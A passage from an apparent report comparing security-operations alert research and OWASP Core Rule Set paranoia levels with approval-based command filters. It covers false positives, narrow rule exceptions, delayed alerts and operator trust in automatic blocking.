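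Grouping similar alerts can discard details. When one source scanned 200 machines, the monitor in Yang and colleagues' study recorded a single alert without listing the machines, so the researchers could identify the target in only 52% of alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

Organisations differ on whether to retire old rules. In *Alert Alchemy*, five of the nine organisations remove a rule once the customer's network no longer needs it, while the others keep it if the threat is serious enough. The company in *Ruling the Rules* seldom deleted rules, and one of its analysts preferred to keep old ones in case an attacker used an old version of a tool. Keeping old rules usually does little harm, since a rule that never matches interrupts nobody. Likewise, the number of rules in a command filter is a poor predictor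 of how many false positives it will produce.

Rules written for a particular setting seem to work better. The company's own rules made up about 3% of the total but contributed to 27% of the true positive incidents. Their average precision in investigated incidents was 74%, compared with 68% and 65% for rules from two suppliers. The company also aimed its rules at the threats most relevant to its customers, so better wording may not explain the whole difference.

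Researchers have also used AI to sort alerts before an analyst sees them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reviews 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026 and finds persistent research gaps. Yang and colleagues point out that such models are hard to train because most public training data label traffic only as "benign" or "attack". Labeling benign triggers as attacks may lead a model to raise even more unneeded alerts, while labeling them as benign requires it to treat activity that looks like an attack as harmless.

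### SQL-like text in web requests

A web application firewall checks requests to a website and can block them before they arrive. It is the closest parallel to a filter on database queries because it also searches for signs of SQL in text that may be unrelated to a database command. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for such firewalls.

In CRS, each rule that a request matches adds to the request's score. According to netnea's *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a limit. Suppose a customer searches a furniture shop for "drop table in oak", and a rule wrongly flags this as SQL and adds 5 points. The firewall would block the search at a limit of 5, but at a limit of 10 it would do so only if other rules added at least 5 more points.

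OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* recommends a limit of 5, because some kinds of attack match only one rule and would never reach 10. Administrators instead control how suspicious the firewall is by choosing one of four "paranoia levels", each of which adds rules to the level below:

| Level | Intended use | False positives, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any website | Hardly ever |
| 2 | Sites with real user data, such as an online shop | Some |
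| 3 | Online banking | Many |
| 4 | An organisation's most valuable systems | A large number |

According to Varnish Software, level 2 adds regular-expression checks for SQL injection, and level 3 adds limits on special characters. The stricter checks catch more attacks, but they also match more ordinary text.

The table gives descriptions rather than measurements. netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* warns that a new installation can produce thousands of false alarms at the higher levels, but calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of harmless requests. OWASP says that removing the false positives at level 4 could take weeks, and that administrators who skip this work may end up disabling the whole rule set. Operators use the same broad override against noisy command filters.

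CRS also allows much narrower exceptions. An administrator can turn off one rule for one field of a web form, so the furniture shop could exempt its search box from the rule about dropping tables but keep it everywhere else. A command filter could similarly exempt the text of a commit message from its rule against force-pushes.

Administrators can also test stricter rules before enforcing them. CRS can run the level 2 rules and record their matches while counting only the level 1 rules towards a block. The administrator then writes exceptions for the false positives and enforces the level 2 rules. The netnea tutorial instead starts with a limit of 10,000, high enough to avoid unwanted blocks while the administrator looks for false alarms.

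A stated reason can be less useful when it cites only a total score. Cloudflare, which runs a version of these rules for its customers, warns that file uploads may trigger the rule "Inbound Anomaly Score Exceeded" at its strictest setting. That reason is true, but it doesn't identify the text that raised the score. CARE, the command filter that adds up four scores, would have the same problem if it showed operators only the total.

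CRS also checks the pages a website sends out. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* warns that the wording of one reader's comment could make a whole blog post inaccessible. Phantom's filter similarly wrongly blocked a journal entry because of a phrase in it.

### Alerts that arrive after the event

An analyst usually reads an alert after the suspicious activity has begun. In the attack that produced 1,101 alerts, the first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, after the compromised server had started scanning other machines. Automatic blocking stopped the attacker's scans of machines inside the centre, but the compromised server stayed online until an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11. By contrast, a command that a filter holds for approval can't run until the operator answers.

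The delay also lets analysts look for patterns across many alerts. An average machine at the research centre set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, while the compromised server set off 1,100. A cluster like that stands out even if nearly every alert is noise. An operator answering prompts has to decide about one command at a time, so a level of precision that is workable for analysts reviewing a queue could be useless to the operator.

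Analysts and operators also have different incentives when they judge a warning. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on many doubtful alarms because they feared failing to report an attack. An operator who refuses a command delays their own work, so studies of analysts may underestimate how readily operators dismiss a warning.

Systems that block traffic automatically resemble command filters more closely than systems that only raise alerts do. Three of the nine organisations in *Alert Alchemy* used an automatic blocking system or had recently used one, and all three named false positives as their greatest concern. One had switched to alerts alone, partly because the system kept discarding legitimate traffic. Another set its most error-prone rules to raise alerts without blocking traffic.

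The research centre blocked sources automatically only when their behaviour matched high-confidence rules, but about 39% of the alerts handled this way were benign triggers. The rules matched scans whether or not the centre had agreed to them.

Distrust can lead an organisation to give up automatic blocking. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because frequent false positives have made them distrust their tools. Before its data breach in 2013, the American retailer Target had disabled a feature of its detection software that deleted malicious files. The software detected the attackers' program and raised an alarm, but staff took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues don't show that Target disabled the feature because of distrust.

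These systems differ from a command filter that asks for approval. A firewall that blocks a customer's search for a "drop table" doesn't ask the customer whether to let it through, so its records can't show how false positives affect an operator's decision to approve a command.
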